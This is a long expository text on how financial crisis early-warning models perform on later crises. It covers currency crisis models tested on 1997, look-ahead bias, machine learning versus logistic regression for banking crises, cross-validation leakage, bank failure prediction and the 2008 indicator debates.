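The second model was Frankel and Rose's regression, which uses annual data on developing countries, including who lent them money and on what terms. Because no country met its definition of a crisis in 1997, Berg and Pattillo compared its estimated probabilities with how far each currency fell that year. Only 13 of the 23 countries had the necessary data. The correlation was 0.33, which could easily arise by chance with so few countries.

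They then tried to improve the regression by adding reserves relative to broad money and a measure of openness to trade. At the 25% cutoff, the new version caught 38 of 60 past crashes, compared with 26 for the original, but its correlation with the 1997 outcome fell to 0.12. Thirteen countries are too few to prove that the additions made the forecasts worse, but the new version fit past crashes much better without visibly improving predictions of new ones.

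Sachs, Tornell and Velasco built the third model in *Financial Crises in Emerging Markets* (1996). They wanted to explain why Mexico's crisis spread to some countries in 1995 and spared others. In their account, investors fled countries with an overvalued currency and a lending boom, but only where reserves were too low to pay them all and the economy too weak to defend the currency with high interest rates. The regression has seven coefficients:

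severity = β₁ + β₂*R* + β₃*L* + (β₄*R* + β₅*L*) × low reserves + (β₆*R* + β₇*L*) × weak fundamentals

*R* is the real depreciation of the currency between the late 1980s and early 1990s, so a low value suggests overvaluation. *L* is the growth in lending to the private sector. The last two terms apply only to countries that meet the conditions. A country counts as having low reserves if its ratio of reserves to broad money is in the lowest quarter of the sample.

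The model explained 69% of the variation in severity in 1995 (an *R*-squared of 0.69), but it was fitted to only 20 countries. In a sample that small, six explanatory terms made of random numbers would explain about 32% on average. Only about five countries had low reserves, and two of the coefficients depended entirely on how those five differed from the rest.

Using revised data for the same 20 countries lowered the *R*-squared only slightly, to 0.66, but overvaluation no longer had a clear effect in countries with low reserves and weak fundamentals. That effect had been one of the main findings. Adding three more countries then reduced the *R*-squared to 0.44.

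To forecast 1997, Berg and Pattillo moved every date in the definitions forward by two years and kept the coefficients from 1995. The forecast ranked Indonesia 14th, though its currency fell furthest, and Argentina second, though it actually ranked last.

| Model | Countries | Rank correlation with 1997 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals approach | 23 | 0.54 | 28% |
| Signals approach, two added variables | 23 | 0.60 | 36% |
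| Frankel and Rose | 13 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Frankel and Rose, two added variables | 13 | 0.12 | 2% |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco | 23 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, best variant | 23 | 0.23 | 5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the last model, because its designers were trying to explain one episode, not forecast the next. However, other economists had applied it to Asia. Even when Berg and Pattillo re-estimated it on the 1997 crises, it fitted them somewhat worse than the signals approach had forecast them.

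### A model revised after the crisis

In 1998 Tornell published a revised version of the model that seemed to contradict these results. Estimated on the 1994–95 crises alone, it forecast the 1997 crises about as well as the signals approach did. This was nominally an out-of-sample test, since he used no data from 1997 to estimate the coefficients.

Berg and Pattillo pointed out that Tornell had made a series of apparently small changes to the original version after the Asian crisis. The original design failed when tested on 1997, while the revised one succeeded. Knowledge of 1997 could therefore have influenced the choice of variables and definitions, even though the coefficients came from earlier data.

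Searching among many indicators creates the same problem. If a researcher tries ten independent versions of a worthless model and each has a 5% chance of forecasting 1997 well by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will succeed. Estimating the successful version only on data from 1994–95 doesn't remove the bias from selecting it for its 1997 forecast.

A fair test of a model uses crises that came after its design was settled, which may be years after the last observation used to estimate it. By this standard, the first year that could fairly test Tornell's version was 1998. Bussière and Mulder (1999) ran that test in *External Vulnerability in Emerging Countries*, and according to Berg and Pattillo the model performed poorly.

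### A more favourable reading of 1997

Reinhart and colleagues looked at the same crises and found the results more encouraging. They scored 20 emerging economies on a weighted composite of signals from January 1996 to June 1997. For currency crises, South Africa ranked first, followed by the Czech Republic, Thailand, South Korea, the Philippines, Greece and Malaysia. Five of those seven had a currency or banking crisis in 1997–98, compared with one of the other 13. A random ranking would do this well less than 1% of the time.

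Reinhart and colleagues' ranking may differ from Berg and Pattillo's partly because of the dates covered. They included the first six months of 1997, so their signals ran up to the Thai crisis in July. This period also extended past the attack on the Czech currency in May, so some of the Czech signals may reflect a crisis already under way. Their composite also gave share prices a large weight, and the two teams' data give opposite results on whether share prices are useful.

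Reinhart and colleagues also qualified two of the apparent false alarms, noting that Greece had an orderly devaluation and that Colombia, ranked eighth, had a devaluation and serious banking trouble. These details are relevant to whether the countries were vulnerable. But if a model's builders can reclassify near misses as successes after the fact, they will count fewer false alarms.

Both rankings missed Indonesia, which came 11th of 20 here. Its economy shrank by 13.7% in 1998, the largest fall among the six Asian economies that *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* compares. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that contagion from other countries may explain why so few indicators signalled there. They may well be right, but this still counts as a miss because officials in Jakarta needed a warning whatever the cause.

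The signals approach looks better when compared with the alternatives available at the time, although a model can beat them all and still miss most crises. In June 1997, a month before the Thai crisis, Standard & Poor's had a positive outlook on Malaysia's debt. Berg and Pattillo cite evidence that currency traders' expectations didn't help predict crises either, and they found interest rate gaps of little use.

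### Forecasts made in real time

After the Asian crisis, the International Monetary Fund began running several models and tracking their forecasts. Berg and Coke describe one that it used internally from 1999, an updated version of a regression by Berg and Pattillo with five variables: overvaluation, changes in reserves, export growth, the current account balance, and short-term debt relative to reserves. Short-term debt relative to reserves had become a popular indicator because of the Asian crisis, so crises after 1999 could be used to test it without the benefit of hindsight.

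Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, call the results of the tracking mixed. One of the two models with a long forecast horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' currency risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear. Two short-horizon private-sector models generally performed poorly.

This test is better evidence than a reconstruction because the forecasters could not know the outcomes and the rival forecasts were ones people actually used. But only one of the four models clearly succeeded, which calls for some caution because the best of several models can do well partly by luck.

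Deutsche Bank's Alarm Clock was a short-horizon model in live use. Peter Garber, a strategist at the bank, described it at a forum in November 2001 (transcript, IMF 2016). The model estimated the chance of a large currency fall in the next month for 19 emerging markets. The bank had published its forecasts since January 2000 and re-estimated the model every six months.

For falls of 10% or more, the model issued 48 alarms in 369 country-months, and there were six such falls. Garber's spoken account of the hits is muddled, but the error rates he gave fit only one set of counts:

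| | Fall of 10% or more next month | No such fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 46 | 48 |
| No alarm | 4 | 317 | 321 |
| Total | 6 | 363 | 369 |

The model caught two of the six falls, and 96% of its alarms were false. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.38, apparently better than that of the signals approach out-of-sample. But if it had caught only one fall, the ratio would have been 0.78, and a model with no predictive power that raised as many alarms would catch at least two of the six about 18% of the time.

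Garber considered the performance reasonably good because the bank judged the model by trading profit. An alarm followed by a 6% fall counts as false in the table, but someone who bet against the currency still makes money. For a 10% fall, the most profitable trigger in-sample was an estimated probability of only about 2.1%. Profits on a simulated trading strategy were about as large in live use as in-sample. A finance minister who has to raise interest rates after each alarm would value the 46 false alarms very differently.

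### A crypto index that flagged every crisis

Model builders often use a walk-forward test instead of waiting for new crises. They step through history and set the warning threshold at each date using only earlier data. This removes one kind of look-ahead bias, but even a perfect detection record in such a test can be weak evidence that the model will predict new crises.

In *ASRI*, Farzulla and Maksakov (2026) built an index of stress in cryptocurrency markets and tested it on four crises: the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens in May 2022, the failures of Celsius and Three Arrows Capital in June 2022, the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX in November 2022, and the US banking trouble of March 2023. With walk-forward thresholds, the index flagged all four. But for the first two, it was in alarm for 47% to 59% of its history, and only about 11% to 13% of the alarms were correct.

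Even a worthless index that is in alarm half the time has a 50% chance of being in alarm when a given crisis starts. The first two crises were also only about a month apart, so one long alarm could cover both. Farzulla and Maksakov acknowledge these limits. They treat the result as evidence against look-ahead bias and don't claim that the index is a proven warning system.

The index, built from four specially constructed sub-indices, separated crisis days from calm days no better than the VIX, a widely available measure of expected volatility in US shares. Each was scored by the chance that a randomly chosen crisis day has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm day, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The index scored 0.866 and the VIX scored 0.875, a difference too small to favour either one.

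The walk-forward test has the same limitation as Tornell's. The thresholds came from earlier data, but Farzulla and Maksakov designed the index after all four crises, and its largest component measures risks in stablecoins, the type of token at the centre of the Terra collapse. They found no sustained false alarms in the readings for 2024 and 2025, which come after the four crises. That is mildly encouraging, but there was no systemic crisis in those years to test whether the index would detect one.

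### How to run a fair test

A fair test has to stop the builder from using later knowledge at each stage, including when scoring the results. This takes five steps:

1. Freeze the model. The builder writes down the crisis definition, countries, variables, thresholds, weights and warning window, as well as what to do when data are missing. Regular re-estimation is fine if its timetable and method are fixed too. Any other change creates a new model with a record of its own.
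2. Date it. Someone independent keeps a copy, and the test counts only forecasts made after that date. The builder also saves the data vintage behind each forecast.
3. Forecast every country in every period. The record has to include the months without an alarm, because nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from a list of memorable warnings.
4. Count every alarm once its window has closed. The frozen definition decides which events are crises, so an orderly devaluation counts only if the definition included it. The builder also reports how many separate crises lie behind the monthly observations.
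5. Compare the model with a simple rival, frozen on the same day. The rival might be a single indicator, such as overvaluation, or a credit rating. It should forecast the same countries and months, with its threshold set to give about the same number of alarms.

The signals approach shows why the last step matters. Of its 83 alarms, 31 were correct, compared with about 22 for random guessing. Suppose that a model using only overvaluation had also issued 83 alarms, 29 of them correct. The full model would still beat random guessing, but the rest of its contents would account for only two of the nine extra correct alarms.

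The main drawback is the wait, because each warning window has to close before the tester can score it, and crises may be years apart. A quicker option is to test an already published model on crises that happened after its publication, as Berg and Pattillo did. The tester should then run every comparable model from that time, because choosing the ones that look promising now would reintroduce hindsight.

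## Testing banking crisis models: simple against flexible methods

Berg and Pattillo tested three currency crisis models on the events of 1997, and two did no better than guessing. One response to such failures is to use methods that can find more complicated patterns. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, economists have tried to predict banking crises with machine learning, in which the data determine much of a model's form. These methods can fit past crises almost perfectly, but researchers disagree about whether they predict new crises better than older methods do. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study divided its data between building and testing models.

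### What each method can fit

Logistic regression multiplies each indicator by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ)))

Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, fitted a model of this kind with ten indicators, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The constant is −2.77 and the coefficient on the credit-to-GDP gap is 0.53. With every indicator at its average, the estimated probability of a crisis beginning 5 to 12 quarters later is 5.9%. It rises to 9.6% if the credit gap is one standard deviation above its average, and to 15% if the gap is two above. A larger credit gap always raises the estimate, and the model can't limit this effect to countries that borrow heavily from abroad unless the builder adds a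 term for that combination.

A decision tree sorts past quarters into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit is more than 10 points above trend and then whether the current account deficit exceeds 4% of GDP. The estimated risk for each group is the share of its quarters that preceded a crisis. A tree can pick up combinations of indicators that nobody specified in advance.

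A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, 1,000 in this study. The software builds each tree from a random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen indicators at each question. This makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out.

Beutel and his co-authors tested two other flexible methods. K-nearest neighbours finds the *k* past quarters with the most similar readings and calculates the share that preceded a crisis, giving closer matches more weight. A support vector machine draws a boundary, which may be curved, between pre-crisis and tranquil readings.

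Flexible methods need data on more crises because they divide the same evidence into smaller pieces. A logistic regression with ten indicators has 11 numbers to estimate, and every crisis helps to estimate all of them. A decision tree with five successive splits can have 32 final groups. If the record holds 13 crises, most groups will contain none, and the estimate for a group that has one may depend on that crisis alone. Such a tree might find that low inflation, high house prices and falling oil prices occurred together before one crisis and in no calm quarter, and would then assign a high risk to any later quarter with the same readings. Counting eight pre-crisis quarters for each crisis adds little information, because those quarters resemble each other.

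### The Bundesbank comparison

The study by Beutel and List of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and von Schweinitz covers 15 advanced economies and 22 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2016. Most of the crisis dates come from the European database by Lo Duca and colleagues. The study leaves out crises with purely foreign origins, because models based mainly on domestic indicators could not have predicted them. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing methods, but it also removes crises that every method would probably have missed.

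A signal counted as correct if a crisis began 5 to 12 quarters later. The evaluation excluded the four quarters before each crisis and the crisis itself.

The out-of-sample test ran from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016. In each quarter, the researchers re-estimated every model on earlier data whose outcomes were already known, though they used revised figures that were not available at the time. A forecast in early 2006 could use observations up to early 2003, plus any later ones whose outcome was already known because a crisis had occurred. The researchers chose the flexible methods' settings, such as the number of neighbours, using only data from before the test began.

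The study's main score was relative usefulness, the usefulness measure from the signals approach divided by the smaller of the two error weights. With equal weights, the study's main setting, this equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect model scores 1, a rule that always or never signals scores 0, and a model with a negative score does worse than never signalling.

The second score, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Farzulla and Maksakov used the same score to compare their crypto index with the VIX.

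With all ten indicators, the results were:

| Method | Usefulness, in-sample | Usefulness, out-of-sample | AUC, in-sample | AUC, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.511 | 0.605 | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 | 0.901 | 0.544 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 | 0.999 | 0.521 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 | 0.997 | 0.366 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 | 0.989 | 0.629 |

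In-sample, the random forest caught all 171 pre-crisis quarters and raised only 16 false alarms. Out-of-sample, it caught 10 of 60 and raised 41 false alarms. Its precision was about 20%, the same as the base rate, so a pre-crisis quarter was no more likely when it gave a signal than on average. Logistic regression caught 45 of the same 60 quarters and raised 35 false alarms, a precision of 56%.

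Extra indicators helped logistic regression and hurt most of the flexible methods. With only credit, house prices and share prices, logistic regression had a usefulness of 0.368 and the random forest 0.246. Adding the other seven indicators raised logistic regression to 0.605 and lowered the random forest to about zero. With only the four macroeconomic indicators (GDP, inflation, interest rates and investment), every method scored below zero, and logistic regression did worse than two of the other methods. The flexible methods scored below zero in 7 of 16 cases across four sets of indicators.

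Beutel and colleagues then changed the weight on missed crises, replaced gaps with growth rates, dropped the 1970s and used Laeven and Valencia's crisis dates. Logistic regression with all ten indicators still had the highest usefulness each time, between 0.485 and 0.527. With growth rates, though, k-nearest neighbours beat logistic regression on credit and asset prices.

A near-perfect fit was itself a reason to suspect overfitting. Suppose the true risk of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the other half. Someone who knew these risks exactly and signalled in the high-risk half would still miss 20% of pre-crisis quarters and raise false alarms in 20% of tranquil ones, for a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on such data must have fitted chance events. Beutel and his co-authors also cite simulations by Boissay, Collard and Smets, in which signals based on even the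 true probabilities missed about a third of crises, and a logistic regression did almost as well.

The evidence against machine learning comes largely from a single global event. In the study's list of crises, the 60 pre-crisis quarters in the test belong to only nine crises, eight of which began between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. Logistic regression scored higher on the test than in-sample, which suggests that this event suited the indicators. The researchers also chose those indicators after 2008, and they mention the global crisis when explaining why they included house prices. All the methods shared this advantage, so it matters less for the ranking than for the score of 0.605. When the researchers estimated the logistic model only on data from the third quarter of 2005 onwards and applied it to the earlier decades, its usefulness was 0.273.

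The out-of-sample AUCs should also be read with some caution. With the macroeconomic indicators, the random forest signalled in none of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and in 66 of the 241 tranquil ones, yet its reported AUC is 0.771. If the threshold were fixed, the AUC could be no higher than 0.73 with those counts. The discrepancy might arise because the threshold was reset every quarter, or because the software automatically reverses a ranking that puts tranquil quarters above pre-crisis ones. The usefulness scores are a safer guide because they can be checked against the counts.

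### An earlier comparison with the opposite result

Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, compared 12 methods on 15 European Union countries with 15 systemic banking crises and found that machine learning generally did better. They used the same window of 5 to 12 quarters and ran two tests. The first was cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. They assigned observations to ten folds at random. The second was a recursive test like the Bundesbank's, starting in the second quarter of 2005.

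K-nearest neighbours ranked first in both tests. In the recursive test, it caught 78 of 91 pre-crisis quarters with four false alarms. Logistic regression caught 81 but raised 91 false alarms.

The two studies define usefulness differently, so the table below uses the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Beutel and colleagues, recursive | Holopainen and Sarlin, recursive | Holopainen and Sarlin, cross-validated |
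|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Decision tree | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| K-nearest neighbours | −0.06 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Logistic regression performed similarly in the two recursive tests, while the random forest was useless in one and good in the other. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because Holopainen and Sarlin weighted missed crises four times as heavily as false alarms when setting their thresholds.

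Beutel and colleagues think the main reason is the training data. More than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters in the earlier study fell inside its recursive test period, compared with a little over 40% in theirs. This is consistent with the earlier study's counts of 93 pre-crisis quarters in the cross-validation and 91 in the recursive test. Its first models therefore had about two pre-crisis quarters to learn from, and nearly everything that later models learned about crises came from the same wave of crises they were tested on.

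A second difference is that the models were given outcomes that nobody knew at the time of the forecast. In their main recursive test, Holopainen and Sarlin labelled each past quarter as pre-crisis or tranquil according to what eventually happened. If a country's crisis began at the end of 2008, a model forecasting in early 2007 already had late 2006 labelled as pre-crisis. K-nearest neighbours could do well simply by copying the previous quarter's label.

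They checked for look-ahead bias by leaving out the most recent quarters before each forecast. Average usefulness, on their definition, fell from 46% to 32%, but the ranking hardly changed, and the conventional methods lost slightly more than the flexible ones. Using outcomes that weren't yet known at the time of the forecast therefore made the scores too high, but it probably doesn't explain why machine learning performed better.

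The third difference is in how the researchers chose the settings. Holopainen and Sarlin chose theirs by cross-validation on the full sample, which included the quarters used in the recursive test. They argue that settings which do well in both tests are unlikely to be overfitted, but the overlap in data makes this less reassuring. To find out how much the overlap mattered, someone would have to rerun their models with settings chosen only from data before 2005.

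### How cross-validation leaks

Cross-validation works well when observations are independent, but crisis data are far from it, because most indicators move slowly and all eight quarters in a warning window carry the same label. If random folds put a country's second quarter of 2006 in the test data, the first and third quarters each have about a nine in ten chance of being in the training data. The model can then label the test quarter correctly from its neighbours without having learned anything about crises in general.

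Holopainen and Sarlin's procedure selected *k* = 2 for k-nearest neighbours, which fits this explanation. An estimate based on only two quarters would normally be very unstable, but it works well if those quarters usually come from the same country, a few months earlier and later. Beutel and colleagues' procedure selected 15 neighbours for the full set of indicators, using held-out blocks of 12 consecutive quarters to choose the settings.

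Keeping each country's quarters together does not solve the problem if several countries share a crisis. A model trained on Spain and Britain and tested on Ireland can still learn from the 2006 and 2007 readings what the months before the global crisis looked like. The oil price, one of the Bundesbank study's indicators, is the same for every country in a given quarter, so a tree can use it to identify the date. This may help explain why the random forest did much worse out-of-sample than in-sample on the three external indicators (the current account, the exchange rate and the oil price). It caught every pre-crisis quarter in-sample with no false alarms, but its out-of-sample usefulness was only 0.117.

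Researchers can reduce this leak by holding out the same block of time in every country, as Beutel and colleagues did. The block should be at least as long as the warning window, and a gap on each side would also remove the quarters next to the training data. The training data can still come from after the test block, so the result isn't a forecast anyone could have made at the time.

Another leak occurs when researchers use the same folds to choose a model's settings and to evaluate it. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings of a worthless method. Each has a true AUC of 0.5, but the measured values vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the 50 results are independent, the best will average about 0.61. In practice, results from different settings are correlated, so the gain is usually smaller. Plain logistic regression has no such settings to choose and so gets no such gain,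 which biases the comparison towards the flexible methods.

To avoid this, a researcher can keep a final test set untouched until the settings are fixed. Nested cross-validation serves the same purpose with less data, by choosing the settings through a separate round of cross-validation inside each training set. Both methods still need splits that keep all observations from the same crisis together.

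Holopainen and Sarlin warned that standard cross-validation ignores dependence between folds and can make flexible methods look more accurate than they are. They used a recursive test to address this, but some other studies have relied on cross-validation alone. According to Beutel and colleagues, a 2018 study by Alessi and Detken reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest, compared with 0.84 and 0.93 for two logistic models. Even if no information leaked between folds, a difference of 0.01 from the better logistic model would be weak grounds for switching methods.

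### Later studies and civil wars

More recent work has also favoured machine learning. Du Plessis's *A Horse Race of Machine‐Learning Methods to Predict Banking Crises* compared 13 algorithms using 12 indicators from 19 emerging and developed economies over four decades. Random forests performed best overall, including in recursive forecasts of later crises, although results for individual countries varied. These forecasts are better evidence for flexible methods than a test on randomly split data would be, and the study covers a broader range of economies than the Bundesbank study. The advantage would be more convincing if it held when settings were fixed before the test period and each wave of crises was counted once.

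In *New forecasting methods for an old problem*, Du Plessis and Fritsche (2025) applied 13 algorithms to 147 years of crises in 17 countries. Random forests and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, were the most accurate, with 77% of forecasts correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when crises are rare. In a similar dataset described by Joseph (2019), with 92 crisis observations and 2,407 others, a rule that never signalled a crisis would be right 96% of the time.

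Political scientists have had a similar dispute over civil wars, which are also rare and have slow-moving predictors such as income and population. Some studies reported that random forests and other flexible methods predicted the start of civil wars far better than logistic regression. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg re-examined this work in *How cross-validation can go wrong and what to do about it*. According to Beutel and colleagues, the two researchers found that using cross-validation both to choose settings and to evaluate models had seriously inflated estimates of machine learning's performance.

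In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found data leakage in the civil war prediction studies that had reported a large advantage for complex models. After they corrected the errors, those models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. This is a good reason to check how a banking crisis study split its data before accepting its ranking of models, though it doesn't prove that every result favouring complex models is affected by leakage.

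### Predicting the failure of individual banks

Country-level banking crises are scarce, but failures of individual banks are much more common. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) collected the accounts of 37,361 US banks. Of these, 5,120 failed, 2,887 of them before 1935 and 2,233 after 1959.

The models are simple regressions. The main predictors are signs of weak solvency, such as low profits, and reliance on expensive funding in place of ordinary deposits. The full version also includes the combination of the two, the bank's age and past growth, and national economic conditions. In the out-of-sample test, the models forecast failures from the information available so far, starting with ten years of data and adding one year at a time.

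| Forecast horizon | 1863–1934, in-sample AUC | 1863–1934, out-of-sample AUC | 1959–2024, in-sample AUC | 1959–2024, out-of-sample AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.864 | 0.851 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| 3 years | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.869 |
| 5 years | 0.739 | 0.775 | 0.831 | 0.805 |

For one-year forecasts, the AUC is only about 0.01 lower out of sample than in sample. Some of the longer forecasts from the earlier period score higher out of sample, which is possible because the two tests cover different years. Correia and colleagues put the typical in-sample AUC for country-level crises at 0.65 to 0.75.

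Thousands of events make the scores much more reliable. If a model truly catches 75% of crises and the test contains nine independent ones, the measured rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 2,233 independent failures, it would be about 1 point. Bank failures aren't fully independent, since many happen together in recessions, but they still provide far more evidence than nine banking crises.

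A large sample also lets researchers test combinations of indicators that they could only guess at with 13 crises. Banks in the worst 5% on both solvency and funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years in both the early and modern periods, compared with an average of 2.5% in the early period and 1% in the modern one. A tree fitted to a few national crises might find a combination that looked just as strong, but there would be too few cases to tell whether it was real.

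The number of failures is only one reason for the better scores. A bank's accounts record its losses directly, while national credit and house prices are more distant signs of trouble. Many banks are also already in serious difficulty a year before they close. Correia and colleagues add that modern supervisors largely decide when a bank fails, and delays in closing weak banks make failures easier to predict. The main results come from simple regressions. They show that a simple model can keep nearly all of its accuracy on new cases when it has enough past cases, but they don't show that a random forest would do better with this much data.

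Even these models would produce mostly false alarms if a supervisor treated every signal as a forecast of failure. In the modern data, the detection rate at the one-year horizon is 92% when the false-alarm rate is set at 10%. But only about 0.34% of observations precede a failure within a year, so only about 3% of signals are followed by one in that time. That may be good enough for deciding which banks to inspect, but not for deciding which to close.

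Correia and colleagues also averaged the forecasts for individual banks to predict the share of all banks that would fail each year. These out-of-sample predictions explained 40% of the variation over the whole record and 81% in the modern period, but they were too low for 1930–33, the worst years of the Great Depression. This test has only one observation per year, and large waves of failures are rare. The 5,120 failures are strong evidence about which banks are likely to fail, but they come from only a few system-wide crises.

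## Finding out why an indicator stopped working

A test on later crises can show that an indicator lost accuracy without showing why. The builder may have overfitted it to the known cases, the causes of crises may have changed, or people may have reacted to its warnings. An overfitted indicator never had much predictive value, so nobody should go on using it. If the causes changed, the indicator may still work in countries where the old conditions persist. If governments headed off crises by acting on its warnings, it worked as intended, and dropping it would be a mistake.

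### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When accuracy falls | Where it falls | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | On the first cases outside the sample, even before publication | On all new cases, including older crises and other countries | The builder tried many candidates, and those with the best scores lose the most |
| Changed causes | When conditions change, perhaps years after publication | Where conditions changed | The indicator still works where the old conditions remain, or its link with crises reverses |
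| Reaction | Once officials or investors start to follow the indicator | Where they follow it and are able to act | Records show policy changes after signals, and crises still follow the signals that nobody acted on |

Extra tests can help separate these explanations. Suppose someone built an indicator from Latin American crises between 1975 and 1995. If it also fails on Asian crises from the same years, a change over time is a less likely reason. If it fails on Latin American crises of the 1950s and 1960s, reaction can't be the reason, because nobody could have responded to an indicator that didn't exist yet. But those older crises may have had different causes. Berg and Pattillo note, for example, that a model estimated on countries without capital mobility may not work in a world that has it.

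The dates alone sometimes rule out an explanation. The signals approach lost accuracy on the crises of 1997, before Kaminsky and her co-authors published it in a journal in 1998, so people reacting to the method can't account for much of that fall.

### The search for the causes of 2008

Economists still disagree about how badly warning indicators failed in the 2008 crisis. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, asked why some countries suffered more than others. They collected data on more than sixty possible causes for 107 countries, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and foreign reserves. They didn't try to explain why the crisis came in 2008, which they considered harder.

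No single figure measures how severe a crisis is, so their model treats severity as a hidden variable that affects several visible ones:

outcome = β × severity + error  
severity = γ × cause + error

The four outcomes were the changes in GDP, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating, mostly over 2008. Each has its own β, and the model estimates both equations together. It estimates a severe crisis if all four outcomes worsen in a country, but treats much of the change as noise if only one does. Rose and Spiegel then added the possible causes one at a time, always controlling for population and income.

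The severity estimates looked sensible, with Iceland hit hardest, but the possible causes explained little. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis, measured by the growth of the stock market's value relative to GDP from 2003 to 2006, predicted severity robustly. The rise in house prices and the quality of bank regulation did not. According to the paper's text, countries with few reserves relative to short-term debt were more vulnerable, but most of the printed coefficients have the opposite sign.

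Overfitting can't explain this failure, because the model fitted even the known cases badly. Rose and Spiegel offer three other possible reasons, assuming that they hadn't missed or badly mismeasured an important cause:

- The causes may have differed from country to country. They found this strained, because the crises struck at nearly the same time.
- A global shock may have hit some countries harder than others for reasons unrelated to the national conditions they measured.
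- A shock in one country, probably the United States, may have spread through links between countries that the model left out.

They considered all three discouraging for warning systems, which would also have to predict when a crisis will come. The last seems less discouraging, since a builder can add trade and financial links to a model. But when Rose and Spiegel tried this in later work, they found only weak evidence, which suggested that countries trading more with the United States had suffered less.

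### Indicators from before the crisis

Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, chose their indicators by reviewing 83 earlier studies to see which had worked before, rather than by collecting explanations of the 2008 crisis. Measures of reserves had been statistically significant in 50 of the studies and measures of the real exchange rate in 48. They then tested these and other indicators on the 2008 crisis, using data from 2007 or earlier.

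Reserves did predict which countries suffered. Frankel and Saravelos compared five measures of reserves with five outcomes: the fall in the currency, share returns, GDP, industrial production and whether the country borrowed from the International Monetary Fund. In the simplest regressions, 13 of the 25 results were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The tests overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 25 independent ones, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. A rise in the real exchange rate predicted which currencies would fall but none of the other four outcomes.

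Other indicators changed direction. In the earlier studies, slow growth tended to come before a crisis. But when Frankel and Saravelos controlled for income, they found that countries that had grown faster had larger falls in output in 2008–09 and were more likely to need the Fund's help. Frankel and Saravelos suggest that fast growth had accompanied credit booms and asset bubbles. We would expect this kind of reversal if the causes of crises had changed, whereas an overfitted indicator would be more likely to show no link at all.

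Frankel and Saravelos therefore reject the view that the indicators from one round of crises are useless in the next. Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, supports them with a stricter test. He took a model that he and Mulder had published in 1999 and applied it to late 2008 without changing its coefficients:

pressure on the currency = −20.78 − 0.38*R* + 0.28*D* + 1.67*C*

*R* is the percentage real depreciation over the previous four years, *D* is short-term debt as a percentage of reserves, and *C* is the current account deficit as a percentage of GDP. Across 19 countries, the correlation between predicted and actual pressure was about 0.59, but it falls to 0.40 without Venezuela. The model ranked Russia 16th, but its actual rank was second.

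The model predicted an average reading of −2, but the actual average was 14. It ranked the countries with some success but badly underestimated the pressure they would all face. This is roughly what one would expect if there was a global shock and national weaknesses partly determined which countries suffered most.

### Why the two teams got different results

Frankel and Saravelos think their choice of dates probably explains their stronger results. Rose and Spiegel used data for calendar years, but the crisis became severe only in September 2008. Frankel and Saravelos measured currencies and share prices from the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers that month to the low point of world share prices in March 2009.

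In an invented example, an overvalued currency rises by 20% between January and August and then falls by 25%. A currency that is not overvalued stays level until September and then falls by 10%. Both lose 10% over the calendar year, so an indicator of overvaluation appears useless. From September onward, however, the overvalued currency falls two and a half times as far as the other.

Combining several outcomes into one measure can also hide an indicator's link to one of them. Japan's GDP fell sharply around the end of 2008, but the yen rose, so Rose and Spiegel's combined measure showed Japan as relatively unaffected. Latvia's economy shrank, but its currency barely moved because it was tied to the euro. Bussière argues that a narrow outcome, such as pressure on the currency, is easier to trace to its causes.

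But the combined measure can't be the whole explanation. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2010) repeated the work with seven measures of severity and six groups of countries, and found no consistent effect of reserves as a share of GDP. However, six of their seven measures concerned output or consumption, and in Frankel and Saravelos's simplest regressions, reserves as a share of GDP didn't predict the fall in GDP either. Reserves predicted it only when measured relative to external or short-term debt, ratios that are a better guide to whether a country could survive a run.

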